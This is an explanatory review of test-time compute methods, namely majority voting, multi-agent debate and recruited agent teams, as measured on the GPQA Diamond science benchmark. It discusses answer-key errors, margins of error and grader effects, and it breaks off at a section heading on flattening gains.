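# Self-consistency, debate and recruited agent teams on graduate-level science questions: accuracy per unit of compute

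## The question, the three methods and the test questions

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Using more of it often raises accuracy without retraining the model. Suppose a chemist has a hard question and a fixed compute budget, say enough for ten ordinary answers. The chemist can collect ten separate answers from the model and choose the most common one. The chemist can also have a few copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own. Or the model can invent a small team of specialists, play every part itself, and work through the question repeatedly until the team approves the result.

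Researchers disagree about whether self-consistency, debate or recruited agent teams give the most correct answers per unit of compute, and about whether more compute reliably helps. Much of the evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web.

### Tokens, temperature and chains of thought

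Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers usually charge by the token, at one price for text the model reads and another for text it writes, so tokens are a natural unit for a budget. A model writes one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a program converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random according to them.

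The sampling temperature controls how random that draw is. If token *i* has score *z*<sub>i</sub> and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*). If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at 0.5 and 67 to 33 at 2. Near zero, the top token is almost always chosen, so ten runs on the same question produce nearly identical text and a vote among them is useless. Voting methods therefore need some randomness or another source of variety.

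A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Simply asking for one can be enough. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, told their models to "solve the following problem step by step" and to put the final answer on the last line. They collected ten chains per question at a temperature of 0.3, with a cap of 2,048 tokens per chain. At that cap, the models would write at most 20,480 tokens per question, or about four million for one pass through GPQA Diamond. A single chain of thought is the single-call baseline, and methods that use more compute have to beat it by enough to justify the difference.

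A system can use extra compute in parallel or in sequence. In parallel, the model makes several independent attempts, which together take little longer than the slowest one if there is enough hardware. In sequence, each step builds on the text before it, so later steps can correct or repeat earlier errors, and the waiting time adds up. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long internal chain of thought before answering, use extra compute in sequence within a single call.

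### Three ways to spend the budget

In self-consistency, or majority voting, the model writes *N* independent chains of thought in parallel for the same question, and a program returns the most frequent answer. The compute used rises with *N*.

In debate, several agents, often copies of one model, answer in parallel, then read one another's answers and revise for a set number of rounds. A vote or a model then gives the final answer. The compute required rises with the number of agents and rounds. Three agents that answer once and revise twice make nine calls, six of which also include the other agents' answers as input.

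A recruited-agent pipeline, such as AgentVerse, begins with a call to the model to generate expert roles for the question. The team then proposes a solution, criticises it and evaluates it. One full pass from recruitment to evaluation is a loop turn, and the system can run several. The compute used depends on the number of recruited agents, criticism rounds and loop turns, and these multiply. Criticism happens inside each loop turn, so doubling both the rounds per turn and the number of turns quadruples the calls to the critics, if every loop runs to the end.

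*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares self-consistency, debate and recruited agent teams on GPQA Diamond while varying these settings. It provides a shared codebase with more than 20 methods of this kind.

### How specialists made and checked the questions

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). "Google-proof" means that a capable person from outside the field should tend to fail even with a web browser and plenty of time. One of its makers describes the process in a post on an NYU site, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The team allowed one round of revision before another specialist tried it. Three non-specialists also tried each question, with large bonuses for correct answers, and spent an average of over 35 minutes per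 question. The team paid its experts almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000 to produce.

Zollicoffer and colleagues report in their summary of the dataset that the skilled non-specialists got 34% right. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so half an hour of searching helped them only a little. Specialists in the relevant field got 65%.

The 35% of cases in which the checking specialist disagreed include both flawed questions and good questions that the specialist got wrong. The GPQA team read the specialists' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist explicitly described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74%, according to the NYU post. The post's author expects up to about a third of all the collected questions to contain some mistake, but still calls the dataset useful.

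The standard version of GPQA has 448 questions, and Diamond is its most selective part. For a question to enter Diamond, both checking specialists had to answer it correctly, or one had to answer correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-specialists also had to get it wrong. The 65% often quoted as the human score on Diamond, including on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, comes from the complete set of questions, before any filtering. Specialists' score on Diamond is high by construction, because questions were chosen partly by whether specialists answered them correctly, so a model that passes 65% on Diamond has not necessarily overtaken specialists.

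### Doubts about the answer key

Agreement between specialists does not guarantee that the answer key is correct. A specialist checking a question can pick the keyed answer for the wrong reason, or find it by elimination when the question is badly worded. The NYU post describes one such question, on quantum computing. It misuses a technical term and contains a wrong coefficient, but at least two physicists could still tell which option its writer had meant. The post's author estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range.

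Later checks offer limited support for that guess. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, gave all 198 questions to 20 new validators, 17 of whom had completed a PhD in a relevant field. The team marked seven questions as unreliable because the new validators disagreed with the original writers. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had already expressed doubt. The team also accepted clarifications or typo fixes in seven questions and changed the answer options in 19, though most often because it needed wrong options that someone could argue for convincingly.

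Other researchers have looked for wrong answer keys by studying how models answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models and looked for questions on which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones do. Of the 165 Diamond questions in their analysis, 6 showed this pattern. They lack the expertise to judge such questions, so they treat every GPQA key as correct, and they note that a tempting wrong option would produce the same pattern. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) includes a manual check of three suspect Diamond questions. There was independent evidence that the key to one was wrong, another was ambiguous, and the third repeated one of its wrong options.

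Seven bad questions out of 198 would amount to 3.5 percentage points. That matters little when two methods both score around 50%, since the same key applies to both, but it matters a good deal near the top of the scale, where a method can lose points for correct answers that the key marks wrong. The NYU author adds that, beyond some level, gains in accuracy will increasingly reflect skill at predicting question writers' mistakes. The strongest models now score near the top, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Differences between methods are easier to see on weaker models, which still have room to improve.

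### Reading accuracy against cost

Comparisons of these methods usually end in a plot with compute per question on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each point is one method at one setting, such as self-consistency with ten samples, and the best results are toward the upper left. The three points below are invented.

| Setting | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A: one chain of thought | 1,000 | 50% |
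| B: a vote over eight samples | 8,000 | 56% |
| C: a debate | 12,000 | 54% |

B uses fewer tokens than C and is more accurate. A and B form the Pareto front, the settings for which no other tested setting both uses fewer tokens and is more accurate. The choice between them depends on whether six more correct answers per hundred questions are worth 7,000 more tokens per question. The front covers only tested settings. A debate with fewer agents might reach 57% accuracy with 5,000 tokens, which would remove B from the front.

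Some plots use a fitted line instead, as in Huang and colleagues, who call the methods above their trend line more cost-effective. The two tests can give different results. A straight line fitted to A, B and C by least squares is at about 51% accuracy at A's level of compute. This puts A slightly below the line, even though no other method on the plot is more accurate with the same compute or less.

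The two-point gap between B and C is four questions out of 198. The limited number of questions alone gives a single pass at around 50% accuracy a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. Epoch AI, a research group that tests many models under uniform settings, runs most of them 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and the standard error of its scores is still around 2–3%. Comparing two methods question by question on the same set reduces the uncertainty, but a two-point gap from one run of each is still weak evidence that voting beats debate.

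Results from different laboratories are even harder to combine. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI measured 55% (±3) and attributes the difference to evaluation settings such as the prompt and the temperature. That ten-point difference is larger than the invented vote's gain over a single call. Formatting alone can lower a score. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers that aren't in the required form, and a few older models scored about 15% under that rule, well below the score expected from guessing. This is a particular risk for pipelines that pass text between many agents, because each agent has to keep to a format.

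### Why votes are easy to count here

GPQA suits voting unusually well because every answer is one of four letters. A program can tally the answers from ten chains of thought and check the winner against a fixed key. The correct option can win without a majority. If a model picks it 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong option gets 20%, and a large enough vote will nearly always select the correct one. But if half of the model's answers go to one wrong option, that option will nearly always win. This is a real possibility on GPQA, because its question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting.

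Even short free-form answers are harder to count, because someone has to decide when two differently written answers are the same. The same problem arises in grading mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Huang and colleagues scored the same method, AgentVerse, at 79.0% when a language model compared its answers with the key and at 25.6% under a text-matching rule. Their best text-matching rule agreed with human graders 65% of the time, while their model-based graders agreed over 98% of the time. A vote on such problems would need a similar grader to group the answers before counting them.

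Self-consistency picks the most common answer, but longer outputs may not have one. Ten drafts of a data analysis or a research article will all differ, so another step has to choose among them or merge them, such as a judge model or, for code, a set of software tests. Debate and recruited teams have an advantage here that a multiple-choice test cannot measure, because their agents can criticise and revise any kind of text. Without an answer key, though, it is much harder to measure whether the revisions improve the text.

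## The direct comparison on GPQA Diamond

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the three methods dates from May 2025. Ye, Huang and colleagues used their MASLab codebase to run self-consistency, debate and AgentVerse on GPQA Diamond, giving each method progressively more compute. All three used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

For self-consistency, they varied the number of parallel solutions. For debate, they varied the number of agents and rounds. For AgentVerse, they varied the number of recruited agents, loop turns and criticism rounds. All three methods used a temperature of 0.5 and a cap of 2,048 tokens on the model's output.

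Identical settings can still favour one method over another. The 2,048-token cap applies to each call, so a debate or a recruited team gets a new allowance every time an agent writes, while a single chain of thought that exceeds the cap stops before it reaches an answer. The temperature matters most for self-consistency, because samples vary less at 0.5 than at 1.

Two of the methods also differ from their originals. The published code for debate tried to extract answers by matching text and often failed, so Ye and colleagues had a language model merge the agents' final answers, which improved debate's results considerably. Debate therefore differs from self-consistency here both because the agents read one another's answers and because a model, rather than a vote, produces the final answer. AgentVerse's published code has separate versions for particular datasets, and Ye and colleagues wrote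 a general version for other questions.

Their default grader was xVerify, a nine-billion-parameter model that checks whether a response matches the answer key. Its developers trained it on long responses to difficult questions with fixed answers, after GPT-4o and human annotators had labelled the responses over several rounds (*xVerify*, 2025). Even the smallest version, with half a billion parameters, outperformed every alternative the developers tested except GPT-4o.

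### What extra compute added

Self-consistency and AgentVerse had the best trade-off between accuracy and compute, with most of their points toward the upper left of the plot. More compute generally raised accuracy for all three methods. AgentVerse gained most when the number of loop turns rose from three to five, and debate gained most from extra rounds. Ye and colleagues published these results as a plot without a table of scores, so readers can only estimate the sizes of the gains.

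If the AgentVerse loop stops as soon as the team approves a solution, the whole gain from raising the limit from three turns to five, apart from random variation between runs, must come from questions on which the team was still dissatisfied after its third attempt.

The plot covers only these three methods. The study's table of default settings shows how they compare with a single call.

### Scores at the default settings

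That table covers 12 methods on ten benchmarks. Its "GPQA" column doesn't name the subset, but every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, the size of the Diamond set. This suggests that the scores are for Diamond and that each method answered each question once, because an average over several runs would usually not give a whole number. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

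| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Correct | Qwen-2.5-72B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 48.0% | 95 | 45.0% | 89 |
| One chain of thought | 53.0% | 105 | 47.0% | 93 |
| Self-consistency | 52.5% | 104 | 49.0% | 97 |
| Debate | 51.0% | 101 | 49.0% | 97 |
| AgentVerse | 51.0% | 101 | 46.0% | 91 |

With Llama, one chain of thought did about as well as the three methods that use more compute, answering one more question correctly than self-consistency and four more than debate and AgentVerse. The extra compute can be large. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, self-consistency used about six times as many tokens as a plain call to GPT-4.1-mini, debate nine times and AgentVerse more than thirteen.

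The order was different with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model of similar size. Self-consistency and debate tied for first, four questions ahead of a single chain of thought, and AgentVerse came last, two questions behind the single chain. Over both models together (396 attempts per method), compared with a single chain of thought, self-consistency got three more questions right, debate got the same number, and AgentVerse got six fewer. These results give someone with a fixed budget little reason to make more than one call.

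The other rankings in the table are no more consistent across models. DyLAN, which adjusts the make-up of its team as the work proceeds, scored highest of the 12 methods with Llama (54.0%) and second-lowest with Qwen (43.4%). Ye and colleagues suggest that Llama may be better at collaborating. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the best method for each model beat a plain call by 4.7 points with Llama and 1.7 with Qwen. But Qwen's best method was self-consistency, whose samples never interact, so its smaller gain is weak evidence about collaboration.

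The ten-benchmark averages are also less reliable than they look. With Llama, self-consistency beats a single chain of thought by about 0.4 points on average. One of the ten benchmarks, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the average by a third of a point, which is most of that lead.

### The margin of error with 198 questions

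One question on GPQA Diamond is worth 0.5 percentage points. The table has no error bars on its accuracies, but their size is easy to work out. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, one can treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The score then estimates the accuracy that a method would have on the whole pool. If the score is *p* and the test has *n* questions, its standard error is

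√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 198, the standard error is 3.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points (14 questions), either way. The 53% for one chain of thought with Llama is therefore compatible with an underlying accuracy anywhere from 46% to 60%, and all the other Llama scores in the table above fall within that range.

This calculation uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%. For a score of 50% on Diamond, the normal and Wilson intervals agree to within about a tenth of a point, so the choice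 makes almost no difference for these models. For a strong model with 188 correct answers, the normal interval runs from 91.9% to 98.0% and the Wilson interval from 91.0% to 97.2%.

If two methods had each answered their own random set of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 points, √2 times that of a single score, because both scores have sampling error. A gap would then need to be almost 10 points to be significant at the 5% level. The largest gap between any two of the five methods with the same model is 5 points.

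### Comparing the methods question by question

All the methods answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower every score. Comparing two methods therefore cancels out much of the luck in choosing the questions. The gap between their scores depends only on the questions that exactly one of them got right.

With Llama, the plain call got 95 questions right and the chain of thought got 105. Whether this ten-question gap is statistically significant depends on how many questions only one method answered correctly. The sign test treats each of these questions as a fair coin toss. If there were only ten, all answered correctly by the chain of thought, coin tosses would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in 500 tries. If there were 50, split 30 to 20 in favor of the chain of thought, they would produce a gap at least as large about 20% of the time. A ten-question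 gap passes the test at the 5% level only if there were 20 such questions or fewer.

The published percentages don't determine the number of disagreements. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models across many tests in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On Diamond, that would be 3.6 points, which corresponds to about 50 disagreements.

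Miller expresses the benefit of pairing through the correlation between the two methods' scores on individual questions. If both methods score near 50% and the correlation is *r*, the standard error of the difference is √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of a single score. For 198 questions, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation *r* | Questions on which only one method is right | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
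|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3.6 points | ±7.0 points |
| 0.8 | 20 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |

Wang's rule corresponds to the middle row. The last row may be more accurate here, because two methods that run on the same Llama model should agree more often than two different models do. Even with the last row's margin, only two gaps in the five-method table exceed it, the leads of a single chain of thought and of self-consistency over the plain call, both with Llama. Self-consistency also uses chains of thought but scored lower than a single one, so its lead over the plain call doesn't show that the extra samples helped.

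### What the scores can and cannot rank

The table is precise enough to show large differences. AutoGen, a framework in which agents solve a task through conversation, scored 41.9% with Llama, answering 22 fewer questions correctly than one chain of thought. That is about three standard errors under Wang's rule, so this version of AutoGen was very probably worse. The table also makes it unlikely that self-consistency, debate or AgentVerse beats one chain of thought by ten points with Llama at these settings.

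The comparison cannot rank those three methods or show that they are equal in accuracy to a single call. With a margin of error of 7 points, the two-point lead of one chain of thought over AgentVerse could reflect anything from a true lead of 9 points to a true deficit of 5. Self-consistency answered one fewer question correctly than one chain of thought, but its true accuracy could still be more than 6 points higher. A gain of that size would justify the extra compute in many settings.

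The scaling plot has the same weakness, since each point also comes from a small test. Chance is less likely to produce a general rise across several settings than any one step, so the finding that more compute generally helped is better supported than the claim that going from three to five loop turns helped most.

Choosing the largest step or the best point also favours lucky results. If ten settings were equally good on every question, we would still expect the best of them to score almost four points above their average under Wang's rule. AgentVerse has three adjustable settings and self-consistency has one, so if the team tried more combinations for AgentVerse, AgentVerse had more chances to get a lucky point near the upper left.

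Voting accuracy can change erratically as samples are added. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) reports a voting setup whose accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 58.5% with two samples to 62.7% with five, fell to 57.3% with nine and recovered to 59.8% with twelve. The spread at each sample size was between about 2 and 5 points. A test of only two sample sizes could therefore have shown accuracy rising or falling with compute, depending on which two were chosen.

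Running every method several times would reduce the error that comes from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. The error from randomness is often large. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds.

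Repetition and pairing work best together, since pairing removes much of the error that remains after repetition. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, slightly fewer than Diamond. For two typical models with accuracy near 50%, a paired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 8 points to reach significance. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers that to 2 to 4 points. Repeating the comparison by Ye and colleagues in this way could give a fair chance of detecting a difference between self-consistency and AgentVerse if the true difference is 4 points, but probably not if it is 1 point.

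Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating runs. It makes runs more alike, but Miller shows it can also move the model's success rate on a question from 60% to 100%, or from 40% to 0%. If success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove. A lower temperature would also change the methods being tested, especially self-consistency.

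### How grading rules reorder the methods

The choice of grader can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of method. Ye and colleagues graded the same methods on MATH under five procedures. In one, Llama-3.3-70B extracted the final answer and then compared it with the answer key. Another used xVerify, and the other three were text-matching rules from earlier work. AgentVerse's score fell from 79.0% to 25.6% when one of those rules replaced the two-step Llama grader.

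The ranking of methods changes with the grading rule, so a bad rule doesn't lower every score equally. MAV, which uses additional model calls to verify candidate answers, ranked first under the two-step grader but tenth under the text-matching rule from DyLAN's own code, while DyLAN moved up from fifth to third. A text-matching rule matches answers written in a particular form, so it favours methods whose prompts ask for that form. Researchers who compare their own method with others under their own rule can therefore find an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

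DyLAN's rule was still the most accurate of the three. The other two agreed with human graders only 41.7% and 27.3% of the time. The two model-based graders both agreed with human graders more than 98% of the time. They also seem to agree closely with each other, judging by AgentVerse's score on MATH, which is 78.6% in the main results table, where xVerify is the default.

Grading should be easier on GPQA Diamond, where the answer is one of four letters, although a team's final message may discuss several options before giving its answer. If xVerify made mistakes on Diamond as often as it did on MATH, it would misgrade about three of the 198 answers from each method, which is as large as the gap between self-consistency and AgentVerse with Llama.

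## The case for sampling and voting

MASLab's scores on GPQA Diamond are too close to rank the three methods. Advocates of voting can argue that this favours self-consistency, because it is the easiest of the three to run. It needs only one prompt and a program that counts answers, and the samples can run in parallel. Advocates also argue that a method that makes twenty calls should have to beat a vote over twenty samples, and that elaborate methods rarely do.

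### The procedure and its first results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Google in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which a model takes the most probable token at every step. They put worked examples in the prompt (eight for arithmetic), though a plain instruction to reason step by step also worked. They drew 40 chains of thought per question, at a temperature of 0.7 for their largest model, and counted only the final answers.

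Sampling and voting assumes that a hard problem can often be solved in several valid ways that all reach the one correct answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to reach different wrong answers. If so, correct chains of reasoning will agree with one another more often than incorrect ones. The method doesn't check the reasoning, so it needs no trained judge or extra data.

Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of ARC (multiple-choice science questions from school exams). The gain was smallest on ARC, which is the closest of the three to GPQA.

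Accuracy depended on how the answers were varied as well as on the number of calls. With LaMDA, another Google model, 40 samples from one prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 27.7%. Shuffling the worked examples into 40 different orders, with greedy decoding each time, raised it only to 19.2%.

These models are long obsolete, but two of the observations still shape how people use the method. Accuracy rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, so that share is also a rough measure of confidence. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples.

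### One question, nine votes

Here is an invented question in the GPQA format, though much easier than the real ones. Muons at rest live for 2.2 microseconds on average. How far does the average muon travel before it decays if it moves at 99.5% of the speed of light?

- A: 66 metres
- B: 660 metres
- C: 6.6 kilometres
- D: 66 kilometres

The answer is C, because time dilation makes the muon's life about ten times longer. Each wrong option comes from a plausible mistake. Forgetting time dilation gives B, applying it backwards gives A, and applying it twice gives D.

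Suppose the correct answer is C, and nine chains of thought end in C, B, C, A, C, B, D, B and C. C gets four votes, B gets three, and A and D get one each, so the program returns C even though five of the nine chains were wrong.

The vote could easily have gone the other way. If the model answers C 50% of the time, B 30%, and A and D 10% each, and the program breaks ties at random, the chance of a correct result is as follows:

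| Samples | Chance that the vote returns C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 87% |
| 50 | 95% |

The first eight extra samples add 23 points, and the next 41 add about 22. The vote settles on C because C is the model's most likely answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that this rule holds in general.

### Giving debate and Reflexion the same budget

New reasoning methods often look better than they are because they use more compute than the baseline. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the reported advantage remained when voting got the same compute budget. The tests covered five datasets: GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH), problems that require theorems (TheoremQA), common-sense questions (CSQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). Most of the tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

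The budget was 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used 20 samples. Debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 queries. Reflexion, in which a model critiques its last attempt and tries again, used ten attempts and nine critiques.

Voting beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where all three did about equally well. Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three. The first round of debate consists of six independent answers, so debate and voting had identical results up to the sixth query. After that, debate gained noticeably less per query than voting. Its later rounds also used more tokens, since each agent had to read the earlier answers. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of the answers with GPT-3.5 and found that it fell with each round of debate. They suggest that the agents were settling on shared mistakes.

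They also tested three prompting methods: Plan and Solve, which asks for a plan first; Least to Most, which splits the question into parts; and Progressive Hints, which feeds earlier answers back to the model as clues. Plain self-consistency beat these methods in most cases. On HotpotQA, Plan and Solve did better when combined with voting, but that is still sampling and voting with a different prompt.

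Tree of Thoughts was an exception. It has a model propose intermediate steps, judge them and abandon the unpromising ones. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, voting was well ahead with GPT-3.5. But with GPT-4, voting levelled off early and Tree of Thoughts won by a wide margin, even after accounting for the compute it used, although it needed a lot of compute to win. The method suits puzzles with steps that a model can check, and few GPQA questions are like that. Still, the reversal shows that a result from one model may not hold for a stronger one.

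### Revision, judging and merging on GPQA Diamond

Junlin Wang, who led that study, also led *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), the AIME competition and a programming benchmark. It covered five ordinary models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and six reasoning models, with DeepSeek-R1 itself in some experiments. The researchers drew 256 samples per question from the ordinary models and 100 from the reasoning models.

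Voting competed with several ways of using more calls:

- In best-of-*N*, the model scores each of its own answers three times from −100 to 100, and a program returns the answer with the highest average.
- In sequential revision, the model criticises its latest answer and rewrites it, again and again. A combined version revises several independent answers in parallel.
- In mixture-of-agents, several agents propose answers and a model merges them.

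Voting beat almost every alternative with two reasoning models, the 70- and 32-billion-parameter distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Among non-reasoning models, voting beat most methods with Qwen2.5-72B, but both kinds of revision beat voting on mathematics and GPQA with Llama-3.3-70B. Wang and colleagues plotted the GPQA results but gave no table of scores, and they ran each revision method only once because of the compute required, so the revision curves are noisy.

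The Llama result deserves some weight because it was consistent across all the tests. MASLab used the same Llama model and found that voting did no better than a single chain of thought. Voting may be a weak method for this model. The 2026 ICML version of *Think Deep, Think Fast* limits its claim that voting consistently beats revision and mixture-of-agents to reasoning models.

*Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that sampling independent chains of thought and taking a vote made reasoning models up to 20% more accurate than extending a single chain with the same budget.

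In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) report GPQA Diamond scores for a related comparison. They generated five answers per question with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared different ways of choosing among those same five answers. The scores are averages over 16 trials.

| How to choose among five answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 67.7% ± 1.4 |
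| Vote | 70.1% ± 2.0 |
| The model judges all five together | 69.1% ± 1.6 |
| The model judges them in pairs | 70.2% ± 2.0 |
| Best of three reward models | 68.4% ± 1.9 |

None of the judges or reward models (separate models trained to score answers) clearly beat the vote, and all of them need extra computation, whereas counting letters takes almost none. But the vote's advantage over a random pick is only 2.4 points, and the intervals overlap.

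At least one of the five answers was correct on 86% of the questions, so a perfect judge would have raised accuracy by another 16 points. The 86% overstates the model's ability, because five random guesses among four options would include the correct one 76% of the time.

### Stopping when the leading answer is settled

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes compute on easy questions. If the first several chains all give answer C, another thirty are unlikely to change the result. Adaptive methods draw samples one at a time or in small batches, and stop once the leading answer looks unlikely to be overtaken. They make fewer model calls but lose some parallelism.

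Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a stopping rule in 2023 that uses only the counts of the two leading answers. It starts by assuming that any split between the two is equally likely, then calculates the probability that the runner-up is really the model's more likely answer. In the muon example, after four votes for C and three for B, that probability is 36%, so sampling should continue. After four votes for C and none for anything else, it is 3%, and a rule with a 5% threshold would stop.

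Komiyama and colleagues use a rule that also allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. It works as follows:

1. After each sample, the program updates a probability distribution over the model's possible answer frequencies. A small extra weight represents unseen answers.
2. From this distribution, it estimates *P*, the probability that the current leader is the model's most likely answer.
3. It converts *P* to a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the samples support the leader. With *s* distinct answers so far, the Bayes factor is approximately *s* × *P*/(1 − *P*).
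4. It stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold, or when the number of samples reaches a cap.

For example, with two distinct answers and *P* = 0.95, the Bayes factor is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38. Sampling would therefore stop if the threshold were 30 but continue if it were 100.

In tests with GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, adaptive stopping matched a fixed vote of ten with an average of three samples per question, and a fixed vote of 100 with an average of about ten. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because it stops earliest on easy questions, which also tend to have short answers. Adaptive stopping also beat fixed votes with other models and datasets, including GPQA Diamond, and did at least as well as the two-answer rule in every test. The savings are likely to be smaller on a set as hard as GPQA, where early samples agree less often.

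The rule approximates the result of an unlimited vote, which Komiyama and colleagues estimated from at least 80 answers per question. The table gives their results for GPQA Diamond.

| Model | One answer | Unlimited vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 72.2% | 8.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 65.8% | 72.7% | 6.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 58.4% | 62.6% | 4.2 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 67.0% | 70.7% | 3.7 |
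| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 72.0% | 73.2% | 1.2 |

Every model gained, by 4.5 points on average. This is better evidence than MASLab's single runs that voting helps on GPQA, although one of the six gains amounts to only about two questions. GPT-OSS-20B's single-answer score here is lower than the 67.7% for a random pick in the five-answer experiment, so its gains in the two tables are not directly comparable.

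### Moving samples to uncertain questions

Someone with a whole set of questions can go further and move samples from settled questions to close ones. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, worked out how much this could save. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers to a question. They define the margin as

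*m* = (√*p*<sub>1</sub> − √*p*<sub>2</sub>)²

and prove that the chance of a vote missing the most likely answer after *x* samples is at most about e<sup>−*mx*</sup>. In the muon example, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, the margin is 0.025. For an easier question with probabilities of 90% and 5%, it is 0.53. One sample on the easier question therefore lowers the bound as much as about 20 samples on the muon question.

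However, the closest questions should not always get the most samples. If the margin is close enough to zero, even a large number of samples will barely improve the odds, and those samples would do more good on other questions. When the margins are known, the best allocation that Feng and colleagues derive gives no samples to questions below a certain margin.

In practice the margins are unknown, so their method, Blend-ASC, estimates them as it goes. At each step it gives the next sample to the question whose leading answer looks least secure. It ranks the questions by two measures of confidence, starting with Aggarwal's two-answer measure and gradually shifting to one that works better with many samples. It excludes any question that has received more than 16 times the average number of samples.

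On GPQA Diamond at a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC matched a vote over 64 samples per question with an average of 8 samples using Qwen2.5-32B and 26 using the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. At a temperature of 1, where answers vary more, it needed 21 and 49 samples respectively. The experiments resampled answers from a stored pool of 100 per question.

These figures cover only the questions on which the model's most likely answer was correct. They show how quickly the method reaches the result of a large vote on those questions, and the saving over all 198 questions could be different. The method also needs a batch of questions that share a budget. A chemist with only one question can stop sampling early but can't use the spare samples on other questions.

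*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) suggests that few questions need a large vote. Its system gives more samples only to questions on which the leading answer is still only narrowly ahead. Of 1,000 questions, 387 were still being sampled at the next reported count, then 226, 152, 50, 19 and finally one. When every question got the same number of samples, accuracy rose with each doubling of that number, but by less each time.

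### The objection that gains flatten early

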